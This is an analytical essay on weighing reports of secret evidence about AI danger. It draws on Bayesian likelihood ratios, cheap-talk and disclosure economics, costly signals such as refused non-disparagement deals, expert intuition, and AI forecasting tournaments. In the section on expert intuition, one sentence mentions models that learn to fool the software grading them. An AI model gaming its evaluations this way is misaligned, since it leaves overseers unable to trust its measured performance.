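How much weight remains depends on what the listener had assumed. If everyone knows that the engineer forms opinions only from internal tests, her report adds almost nothing. It adds more if she had seemed to rely on papers anyone could read.

People are bad at making this correction unaided. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh evidence from an invented trial in which pairs of witnesses said the same thing. When participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they consistently gave the second witness as much weight as the first. When they estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, the second witness usually counted for less. The study was small, and it concerned two witnesses rather than one person's opinion and report, but it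 is a good reason to write the numbers down.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

Forensic scientists often sum up their findings as a likelihood ratio. An expert might say that a DNA match is a thousand times more probable if the blood came from the defendant than if it came from somebody else. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, objected that Bayes' rule does not justify a juror in multiplying their own odds by the expert's ratio. The rule says to multiply odds by a likelihood ratio, but it describes how one person should revise their own beliefs. The expert's ratio depends on the expert's judgments, such as which statistical model to use, and a juror has no general reason to share them.

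In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) called this a straw man. They agreed that jurors must form their own ratio and said nobody had ever recommended otherwise. In their account, an expert explains the figure and faces cross-examination, and the jury then accepts, rejects or modifies it.

Lund and Iyer (2022) answered with quotations in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*. In one from 1992, Robertson and Vignaux recommended that an expert in a paternity case tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply, so the practice had some basis. But the two sides agree on the logic, which applies to anyone who hears a report of hidden evidence.

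In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, Lund and Iyer (2024) show how a listener should weigh an expert's opinion, using the example of a layperson, Alice, and a fingerprint expert, Bert. Alice's evidence is the fact that Bert gave his opinion, so she asks how many times more likely he was to give it if the prints came from the same finger than if they didn't. This is her likelihood ratio. When Bert declares a match, her ratio is only 4, because she knows little about how he performs. She then sees a large study in which fingerprint examiners declared a match in 61.4% of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Her ratio rises to 358. In another example, Bert says that his own likelihood ratio is a billion, but Alice has no record of what he says in other cases, so hers is about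 2.

Lund and Iyer chose their assumptions for convenience, and an Alice with different assumptions would get different values. The example still shows why a confident report from an untested speaker shouldn't change a listener's belief much.

A record of past answers can show that a neutral-sounding answer favors one side. Lund and Iyer cite a study in which firearms examiners compared cartridge cases. The examiners answered "inconclusive" in 1% of comparisons where the same gun had fired both cases and in 33.7% where different guns had, so that answer was about 33 times as common when the guns were different.

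The four-number calculation meets the objection because e, d, h and f are all the listener's own estimates. The engineer may think, and even say, that her test result makes a catastrophe a thousand times more likely, but the formula doesn't use her number. The listener estimates how often someone like her would say such a thing with strong evidence and without it. Two listeners who know different things about her can reasonably get different answers. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) leaves for further work the question of how listeners should combine an expert's ratio with what they know about the expert's trustworthiness. Using hit and false-alarm rates is one simple way to do it.

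### Where the calculation breaks down

Alice could look up thousands of fingerprint comparisons, but nobody has a table showing how often AI engineers report secret evidence of catastrophe and turn out to be right. Schum faced the same difficulty with Pelser, since the murder happened only once. He argued that we can properly estimate a witness's hit and false-alarm rates from what we know about the witness, such as the story of the workbench. These estimates are still guesses, and he tested his conclusions by varying them. Lund and Iyer similarly proposed in 2017 that anyone who presents a likelihood ratio should show the range of values that reasonable assumptions allow.

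The range is wide for the engineer. The table shows where a listener who started at 10% ends up when one of the four numbers changes and the others stay at their original values.

| Number changed | Lowest and highest values | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| e | 0.4 and 0.8 | 24% and 37% |
| d | 0.05 and 0.2 | 39% and 22% |
| h | 0.5 and 0.9 | 27% and 32% |
| f | 0.02 and 0.3 | 36% and 16% |

The listener should go only to 11% if all four take their least favourable values at once, and to 56% if they all take their most favourable. A listener shouldn't treat 31% as precise, but the exercise still shows that f is more worth investigating than h. Gittelson and colleagues made a similar point about courtrooms, where they think weighing evidence is generally a matter of orders of magnitude rather than decimal places.

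A listener who is unsure about a rate must average the probabilities of hearing the report before dividing them, rather than average the possible likelihood ratios. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to be a careful speaker, with f = 0.05 and a ratio of 4, or a careless one, with f = 0.4 and a ratio of 1.45. The two ratios average 2.7, but the correct ratio is about 2.0. It is lower because careless speakers make more reports, so hearing one raises the chance that the engineer is careless, in this example from 50% to 74%.

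The chance that the speaker is careless rises more when the claim is implausible. If the listener had begun 90% sure of the claim, that chance would have risen only to 57%. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason this way. Participants read expected claims, such as that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, or unexpected ones, such as that Valium is. They trusted a speaker less after an unexpected claim, and were less swayed by speakers they thought unreliable.

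It is reasonable to judge a speaker's reliability partly by how plausible her report seems, but this has an awkward consequence for arguments about AI. Someone who already expects a catastrophe will think better of the engineer after her report than a sceptic will, so the two may weigh her next report differently. Collins and colleagues describe computer simulations in which this kind of updating typically splits a group into opposed camps. Those simulations allow for speakers so unreliable that listeners treat their claims as evidence for the opposite.

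The formula also assumes that h and f are the same whether or not the claim is true. Schum and Martin found that likelihood ratios are very sensitive to small departures from this assumption. Suppose that a company works harder to silence its staff when a danger is real, so that h is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The engineer's ratio drops from 4 to about 2.1, and the listener's probability should end up at 19% instead of 31%. The formula can also make the ratio too low. Suppose that people who have seen nothing make reports only when a real danger has alarmed the office. Then f might be 0.05 if the claim is true and zero if it is false. The ratio is now 6.25, above the ceiling of 6 that the formula implies, because even a report from someone who had seen nothing would be evidence of the danger.

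Finally, evidence comes in degrees of strength, but the formula treats "strong evidence" as something a speaker either has or lacks. Suppose the engineer uses the phrase only for evidence that she would have 10% of the time if the claim were true and 0.1% of the time if it were false. The ceiling is now 100. With the original hit and false-alarm rates, however, her report has a ratio of only 2.5, because such evidence is rare and false alarms outnumber it. If her stricter standard also cuts her false-alarm rate to 0.005, the ratio is nearly 15, and her report raises a probability of 10% to 62%.

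A listener can ask her which standard she means. She may be able to say how surprised she would be to see such evidence if the claim were false, without revealing what it is. But her answer is another statement to weigh, and without a record of her past answers, the listener should treat it as cautiously as Alice treats Bert's billion.

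## Why speakers may claim more evidence than they have

The false-alarm rate depends partly on what the speaker hopes to achieve. An engineer who warns about an AI model usually wants something to happen, such as a delayed release or a new law. If she expects her listeners to do too little when told the plain truth, she has a reason to exaggerate, even if the danger is real.

### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on what the speaker says. In the model, the further apart their interests are, the less the speaker can convey, even if the listener understands the speaker's motives perfectly.

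In a simple version of the model, the danger of a new AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants to set a level of caution equal to the danger. The engineer has seen the true number, but she wants the level of caution to be 0.1 higher than the danger. If the regulator believed her exact figures, she would say 0.6 after seeing 0.5. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2 instead, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from her figures.

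The regulator can still believe her if she is vaguer. Suppose she says "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator responds with the middle of the range she reports, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If she has seen 0.2, she would like a level of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". If she has seen 0.5, she would like 0.6 and truthfully says "high". The boundary has to be at 0.3 because with any other boundary she would sometimes gain by using the wrong word.

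If she wanted only 0.05 more caution than the regulator, she could use three words instead of two, and with a gap of only 0.01 she could use seven. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the regulator can learn nothing from her.

"High" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, a wider range than "low" covers, so the regulator learns much less from it. Listeners learn a good deal when someone who is inclined to warn says that a model is fine, but her warnings leave it unclear how bad the danger is. When a company wants to release its model, however, its admissions of danger are more informative than its reassurances.

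Nobody in this model is deceived, but some information doesn't reach the regulator. If an engineer has seen 0.95, she badly wants the regulator to know it, but the regulator responds to her "high" exactly as if she had seen 0.35.

According to a lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything if they and the listener want the same thing, but talk is worthless if their interests are directly opposed. Disputes about AI mostly fall between these extremes. An AI company and a regulator both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much profit is worth giving up to make one less likely. In the lecture's model, the listener also knows how large the disagreement is. In practice, a legislator may have no idea how much more caution an engineer wants than they do, and may ignore someone who shares nearly all their aims.

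### When refusing to show evidence looks bad

If listeners can check evidence once they see it, they can learn from a refusal to show it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can keep quiet about a product's faults but can't lie about them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad, so his best policy is to reveal everything. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

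Suppose that AI companies score their models for safety from 1 to 10, that every score is equally common, and that customers know the scores exist. If no company published its score, customers would assume an average of 5.5, so every company with a 6 or better would publish. The companies that stayed silent would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. The remaining companies would average 2, so those with a 3 would publish, followed by those with a 2. Customers can therefore assume that a silent company scored 1.

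The same reasoning applies to warnings. A speaker who could show her evidence of danger and doesn't probably has little.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these two kinds of model as the ends of a range. In one, speakers can withhold evidence but not lie, and in the other, they can lie freely. A report of unshareable evidence is close to cheap talk, but lying can still have consequences for the speaker. For example, an engineer who invents a test result may lose her reputation if the company later publishes the real one.

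According to a Duke University (2025) lecture, the disclosure argument assumes that the speaker always has the information and listeners know this, and that disclosing it costs nothing. Milgrom added that the buyer must be able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

Later economists dropped these assumptions. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, according to Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, is that a manager may have no information to release. Investors can't tell a manager with no news from one hiding bad news, so managers publish good news and withhold the rest. Jorgensen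 and Kirschenheiter found the same pattern for information about risk, and showed that managers disclose more when they are more likely to be informed.

A credible excuse for secrecy has a similar effect. Imagine twenty engineers who want the public to take their warnings seriously. Their evidence ranges in strength from 1 to 10, with two engineers at each level, and one of each pair has signed an agreement that forbids her to show it. Outsiders can't tell who has signed. The ten who signed say their evidence is confidential, and so do the four who didn't sign but whose evidence has a strength of 4 or less. The average strength of these fourteen engineers' evidence is about 4.6. The other six publish because their evidence is stronger than that average.

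Without the agreements, outsiders would have assumed a strength of 1 for any evidence an engineer refused to show. With them, an assumption of 4.6 is fairer to most of the engineers who signed, but it is far too low for the one at 10 and far too high for the free engineers at 1 and 2. If only one engineer in ten had signed, fewer of the others would use confidentiality as an excuse, and the average strength of the evidence said to be confidential would be about 2.9. So a listener who hears that evidence is confidential should first find out how common genuine confidentiality agreements are among people in the speaker's position.

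Listeners can usually check a speaker's claim that evidence is confidential, because an employer can confirm that a confidentiality agreement exists without saying what it covers. It is much harder to check a claim that evidence is too dangerous to publish, since nobody can judge how dangerous an argument is without knowing roughly what it says.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay on LessWrong. She described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years for largely secret reasons. The organisation said disclosing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

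Taylor argued that forecasts that a technology will arrive soon attract money. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, though she noted that many people already considered it a failure by 2013. She thought AI groups also had a reason to exaggerate how close their competitors were, because fear of rivals attracts money. She also said that AI researchers had shunned Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to AGI. If critics are punished for speaking, outsiders will hear from too few of them.

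Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam" because he thought it wrong to call people liars when they honestly report biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know whether the investment fraudster Bernie Madoff had been fully aware that he was lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Taylor has a point when a listener is deciding how much weight to give a report, because a sincere false alarm misleads as much as a dishonest one. Alexander's distinction matters when the listener wants to reduce false alarms, because penalties that deter liars have little effect on people who believe what they say.

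Alexander also said that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late forecasts. Taylor denied that she could have done so honestly, but other participants soon offered material for one. One said late forecasts were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises had led to funding cuts. They named Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as prominent researchers who had said AGI was far away. Another participant pointed out that a researcher who calls AGI remote but ordinary AI hugely useful gets most of the benefits of seeming important without having to worry about catastrophe.

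These replies show that a listener can't work out which way forecasts lean by listing motives, since a clever person can find motives for either side. The opposing incentives may still not cancel out. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers on which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating. The results would be better evidence than a list of motives.

A commenter with no connection to MIRI raised a different objection, imagining a researcher, Alice, who has a sound but dangerous argument. Alice can't publish it, and she can't explain why if describing the danger would give the argument away. If everyone then treats her as a fraud, they punish her for knowing something. Another participant gave an example involving biological weapons. A sceptic writes that such weapons are too hard to make to be worth worrying about. Alice knows how to make one but says nothing, because a reply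 would do more harm than the sceptic's mistake. Readers see no rebuttal and may wrongly conclude that none exists.

Taylor answered that people can nearly always defend secrecy in general terms, using historical cases or invented examples. She thought that someone who wouldn't do even that might be right but probably wasn't, and should lose some reputation for it. This rule seems reasonable, because Alice could keep her recipe secret but would be expected to explain what sort of thing she is hiding and why it would be harmful. Another participant suggested that forecasters say how much of their view rests on reasons they won't share, and publish their other reasons.

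Some exaggeration in these debates is unintentional. Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator who worked at MIRI, pointed out that a person might reasonably act on a 5% chance of having Lyme disease, because treatment works best early. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI has a small chance of arriving within ten years may spend all their time preparing for it. Others then say that this person "has short timelines", and listeners wrongly conclude that the person expects AGI soon.

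Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment research, agreed with Taylor that incentives pushed forecasts towards early dates. But he then did what her essay criticised, saying that he put significant probability on short timelines but wouldn't explain why. He said his reasons were complicated and he didn't think he could convey them. He wasn't asking for money or claiming to guard a dangerous secret, so he had less reason to exaggerate than the organisation in Taylor's essay.

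Six years later, a participant who had worked on practical uses of deep learning returned to the thread and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives. The participant still thought some of them made bad arguments and were too quick to equate human abilities with what machines could already do.

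The organisation's forecast runs until 2039, but it looks much better now than it did to Taylor. That counts against dismissing a claim because the speaker profits from it. We learn less from it about the secret reasons, because people who relied only on the public record of AI progress, or who simply wanted to sell AI, could have made the same forecast.

### Who gains from which claim

A motive to exaggerate matters most when it favors the claim being made. The table below lists some of the main pressures on people who speak about AI risk. The entries for company leaders are drawn partly from Taylor's essay, and those for nonprofits and academics partly from the replies to it. One participant observed that universities and think tanks sell guidance, so they benefit when people believe that a technology brings both great opportunities and great risks.

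| Speaker | Gains from saying that AI is near or dangerous | Gains from saying that AI is distant or safe | Statement against the speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Investment, recruits, a reputation for powerful products | Fewer regulations and lawsuits, easier sales | Telling investors that progress has slowed, or regulators that a model is unsafe |
| Company staff | Influence over the company, public attention | Job security, share value, good relations with colleagues | Publicly criticising an employer while holding its shares |
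| Safety nonprofits | Donations, political influence | Respect from scientists who dislike alarm | Saying that the danger is smaller or further off than they had thought |
| Academics | Grants, demand for their advice | Standing in a field that remembers past hype | Saying that their own methods are dangerous, or that the risk they study is minor |
| Sceptics | Attention as a convert | A reputation and an audience built on doubt | Admitting that they underestimated AI |

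A statement against interest is more credible because the speaker is less likely to make it falsely. The participant who admitted to having been too bearish gained little by it. Hinton and Bengio used to say that AGI was far away, and now warn about the technology they helped create. Their warnings have brought them some attention, but they have also had to say that their life's work may be a threat.

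Whether a statement is against someone's interest often depends on the audience. An executive who tells a regulator that the company's next model may be dangerous invites restrictions, but investors may take the same statement as a sign that the company is ahead of its rivals. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter mention accounting models in which a firm has more than one audience, and having more than one can keep a speaker more honest. An executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away and tells legislators that there is no hurry to regulate has probably misled one of them. A listener should give more weight to a claim that the speaker makes to both groups, especially if it hurts the speaker with one of them.

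Incentives affect what people believe as well as what they say. Someone who joins a safety nonprofit probably took the danger seriously beforehand and then spends years among colleagues who agree, while someone who joins an AI company has usually decided that working there is acceptable. Both can make statements that lean toward their employer's position without lying.

### Acts that cost something

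A costly signal is an act that would be worth the sacrifice only if the speaker believed the claim. Milgrom mentions Michael Spence's well-known 1973 example, in which talented workers use higher education to show employers their talent. Education works as a signal because talented workers buy more of it than others do. For a warning about AI, the sacrifice has to be greater than what an insincere speaker would gain from the act, but small enough that a sincere speaker would still make it.

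Economists also study "burning money," in which a speaker visibly gives up wealth while making a claim. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this can convey more than cheap talk. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, proved their conjecture that as the most a speaker can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk, so a token sacrifice adds very little to what the speaker can convey with words.

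In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI would lose the shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. His shares, which were most of what he owned, were worth about $1.7 million according to Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he too had refused to sign, and that his shares were worth close to $1 million.

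After the publicity, OpenAI dropped the threat and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The signal is just as strong, because it depends on what he expected to lose when he decided. It is hard to see why someone who didn't believe his own criticisms would have given up most of his savings for the freedom to make them. The case also gave outsiders reason to reinterpret the silence of other former staff, which could have passed for reassurance before Piper's report. Afterwards, it was clear that many of them couldn't speak without risking a fortune.

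Above all, Kokotajlo showed that he cared about being able to criticise OpenAI. He told Roose that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Aschenbrenner was also worried, but he thought the technical problems were solvable and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Both men had worked inside the company and had been willing to make sacrifices for their independence, yet they disagreed about how likely disaster was and what to do about it.

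In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Leaving a leading AI company usually means giving up a high salary and some future shares. But it is harder to estimate how much Coxon gave up than in Kokotajlo's case, because outsiders don't know what Coxon kept or could earn elsewhere. The resignation is also better evidence for the claim about irresponsible conduct than for the claim about extinction, because a researcher inside Anthropic can see how the company behaves, while whether AI will cause extinction depends on much that nobody has yet observed.

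Colleagues with similar access may decide to stay. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Hubinger may stay to make the technology safer from the inside, while Coxon may have left because staying seemed to help a reckless company. Listeners who treat every resignation as a sign of danger and every decision to stay as a sign of safety would misread people like Hubinger.

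Companies can take costly action too. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

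That estimate concerns the delay's effect on the world, whereas the strength of a signal depends on how much the company gives up. A company that paused while its rivals carried on could lose a great deal of business even if the danger arrived at almost the same time. But if Anthropic's own progress slipped by only a few days, it gave up little. Outsiders also can't see when training would otherwise have begun, and a delay can win goodwill from regulators and from researchers the company hopes to hire. The announcement is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about them than Kokotajlo's refusal was about him. Amodei said that no incident prompted it, so listeners shouldn't take it as a hint of a frightening secret result.

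Even a great sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere, and the four-number calculation gives a rough estimate of how much that should move a listener. The engineer's report raised a listener's probability from 10% to 19% when her false-alarm rate was 0.2. If half of those false alarms would be lies and half honest mistakes, and she backs her report with a sacrifice that no liar would make, the rate falls to 0.1 and the listener should go to 25%. This holds even if only one sincere speaker in ten would make the sacrifice, provided that those with strong evidence and those who are honestly mistaken are equally willing to make it.

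Speakers who make a sacrifice to back their claims may not be the ones with strong evidence. A careful engineer with strong evidence may still have doubts and keep her shares, while a colleague who has misread a modest result may be certain enough to give up everything. If one in ten of those with strong evidence would make the sacrifice, but three in ten of the honestly mistaken would, the listener's estimate should rise only to 16%. That is less than the 19% the speaker's words alone would have justified, even though the listener can now be sure that she means them.

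## How reliable experts are when they cannot state their reasons

An engineer who sincerely believes her warning about an AI model may still be wrong. If her evidence is an intuition built up over years of work, others can ask whether that kind of work teaches people accurate intuitions.

### When to trust intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition is a kind of recognition that people can acquire only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and if they have had long practice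 with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and a nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out whether she was right. Some nurses have been able to tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive.

At first, these nurses couldn't tell researchers how they knew. The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Skilled questioning can therefore sometimes recover evidence that experts can't state unaided.

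Stock traders don't meet the first condition. If public information could predict how well a share would do, the price would already reflect it, so a trader has no reliable cues to learn however long he works. Kahneman and Klein say much the same about long-term political forecasts. In Philip Tetlock's study, experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected many of them. Each new case made him more confident in his intuitions.

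Even real experts are usually good at only some parts of their job. Auditors who judge unpaid invoices well may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Experts and the people watching them both find it hard to tell where the skill stops.

An expert's confidence doesn't help much in judging whether her intuition is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he still felt sure of them. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. Weak but repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure, so that they speak too assertively and others believe them too readily. A listener learns more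 by asking what work the speaker does and how she finds out when she is wrong.

### Which judgements about AI meet the conditions

An engineer who trains language models constantly makes small predictions, such as whether a training run will become unstable or whether new data will raise a score. She finds out within days or weeks whether she was right, and in a few years she may check hundreds of predictions this way. If she feels that next month's model will be much better at programming than this month's, her feeling deserves about as much respect as the nurse's.

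Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder to learn. The engineer soon finds out how the model scored on a test, but she may never find out whether the score predicted any harm. Suppose she expects a model to help criminals, the company adds safeguards, and nothing happens. She may conclude that the safeguards worked, while a colleague who was never worried concludes that they weren't needed. Both could become more confident with each release like this without becoming more accurate.

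Nobody has had practice at predicting an AI catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, because none has happened. The closest case in Kahneman and Klein is firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Those firefighters had plenty of experience, but none with that problem. A bare feeling that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, therefore deserves little weight. People are about as likely to have such a feeling without good evidence as with it, so the hit and false-alarm rates in the four-number calculation are close together.

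Even an unprecedented disaster may have familiar parts. An engineer who has watched dozens of models learn to fool the software that grades them may be a good judge of whether the next one will. But her prediction of extinction also depends on whether companies would notice, whether the model could act on a large scale and whether anyone could stop it, and training models teaches her little about most of these. A listener can ask her which parts of the prediction she has practice in judging. Her answer is informative because, as Kahneman and Klein noticed, people in fields with clear feedback, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to resist giving opinions outside their competence.

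### What secret access is worth

Some experts could state their reasons but aren't allowed to. Listeners often assume they judge better because they have seen more. The best-known test of that assumption comes from the United States intelligence community.

Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence community sponsored two ways of pooling many people's forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz 2022). One was an internal prediction market, where staff with access to classified material traded on world events and the price of each bet served as a probability. The other came out of a public forecasting tournament funded by the community's research agency, IARPA. In one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers used public sources to estimate probabilities, and an algorithm combined their answers. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*,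 written by organisers of the team, explains that they hoped to improve forecasts by training people and bringing them together.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the two in 2015 on 139 geopolitical questions. The volunteers' combined forecasts had an error 34.7% lower than the classified market's, measured by the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened. Someone who gives 80% to an event that occurs has an error of 0.04, and someone who gives it 60% has an error of 0.16. A score 34.7% lower therefore doesn't mean the volunteers were right 34.7% more often.

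News reports turned this into a claim that "superforecasters", the small group with the best records in the tournament, were 30% better than intelligence analysts with classified information. Oliver pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the study wasn't about superforecasters. The public side drew on people selected from the tournament's much larger survey group.

A bigger problem is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. Polls combined by a good algorithm generally beat prediction markets, whoever takes part. The gap seems smaller when the classified market is compared with the Good Judgment Project's own markets. Nobody gave the analysts the same poll and algorithm, so we don't know how they would have done with them. The study suggests that on these questions, secret information wasn't valuable enough to make up for a weaker way of combining opinions, but it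 doesn't show that such information is worthless.

The choice of questions also matters. They had to be ones a government could put to the public, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and newspapers cover those closely. Classified material might help far more in judging whether a country is hiding a weapons programme.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, looked at written intelligence reports instead. Analysts stated their own probabilities before and after reading the reports, and reading didn't make them more accurate on average. When they changed their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*,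 disputed the study's comparison between the reports and the market, and the question remains open.

Staff at AI companies probably have a larger advantage on some questions. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, by a safety researcher outside the companies, measures this head start by how long outsiders wait to learn the same things. The researcher says it is limited because employees see private information only from their own company, while the important news may be at a competitor. Companies also keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and well-connected outsiders hear a lot of gossip. The researcher was unsure of the overall estimate and added that a two-month head start would be worth much more if progress sped up.

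Early access to hidden material helps most with questions that can nearly be answered from it, such as how well an unreleased model can write software. It helps much less with predicting how governments will react to that model or whether it will lead to a catastrophe, because nobody inside the company has seen those things either.

### How forecasters of AI have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. They mostly failed to agree about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

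By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
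| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would be a mistake because the same rapid progress lay behind all the outcomes. But the ratios are a reason to trust the experts more than the superforecasters on the pace of AI.

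Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like carbon capture and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that existing trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual ones, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

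The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their views of extinction risk were all close to zero. Someone with a good forecasting record who thinks the danger is small is therefore no more credible about it than an equally accurate person who thinks it is large. But the data are only weak evidence that accuracy and views of the risk are unrelated, because the participants were of similar ability and most of the questions had nothing to do with how an AI might escape control.

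*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a survey by Epoch AI, found a similar result in a very different group of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. The group predicted test scores well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They did worse on effects in the wider world, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

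These forecasters also misjudged how secretive companies would be. They expected AI to reach 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and it reached 82%. Many had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would bring unwelcome scrutiny, but the companies reported them. Outsiders who try to correct for what companies hide can overcorrect, and companies' past disclosures are a better guide to what they will report than a theory about their motives.

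The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the great majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

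The panel has been raising its expectations, but it has struggled to keep up with AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

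Todd also compared how well several groups had predicted progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd found that a listener would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

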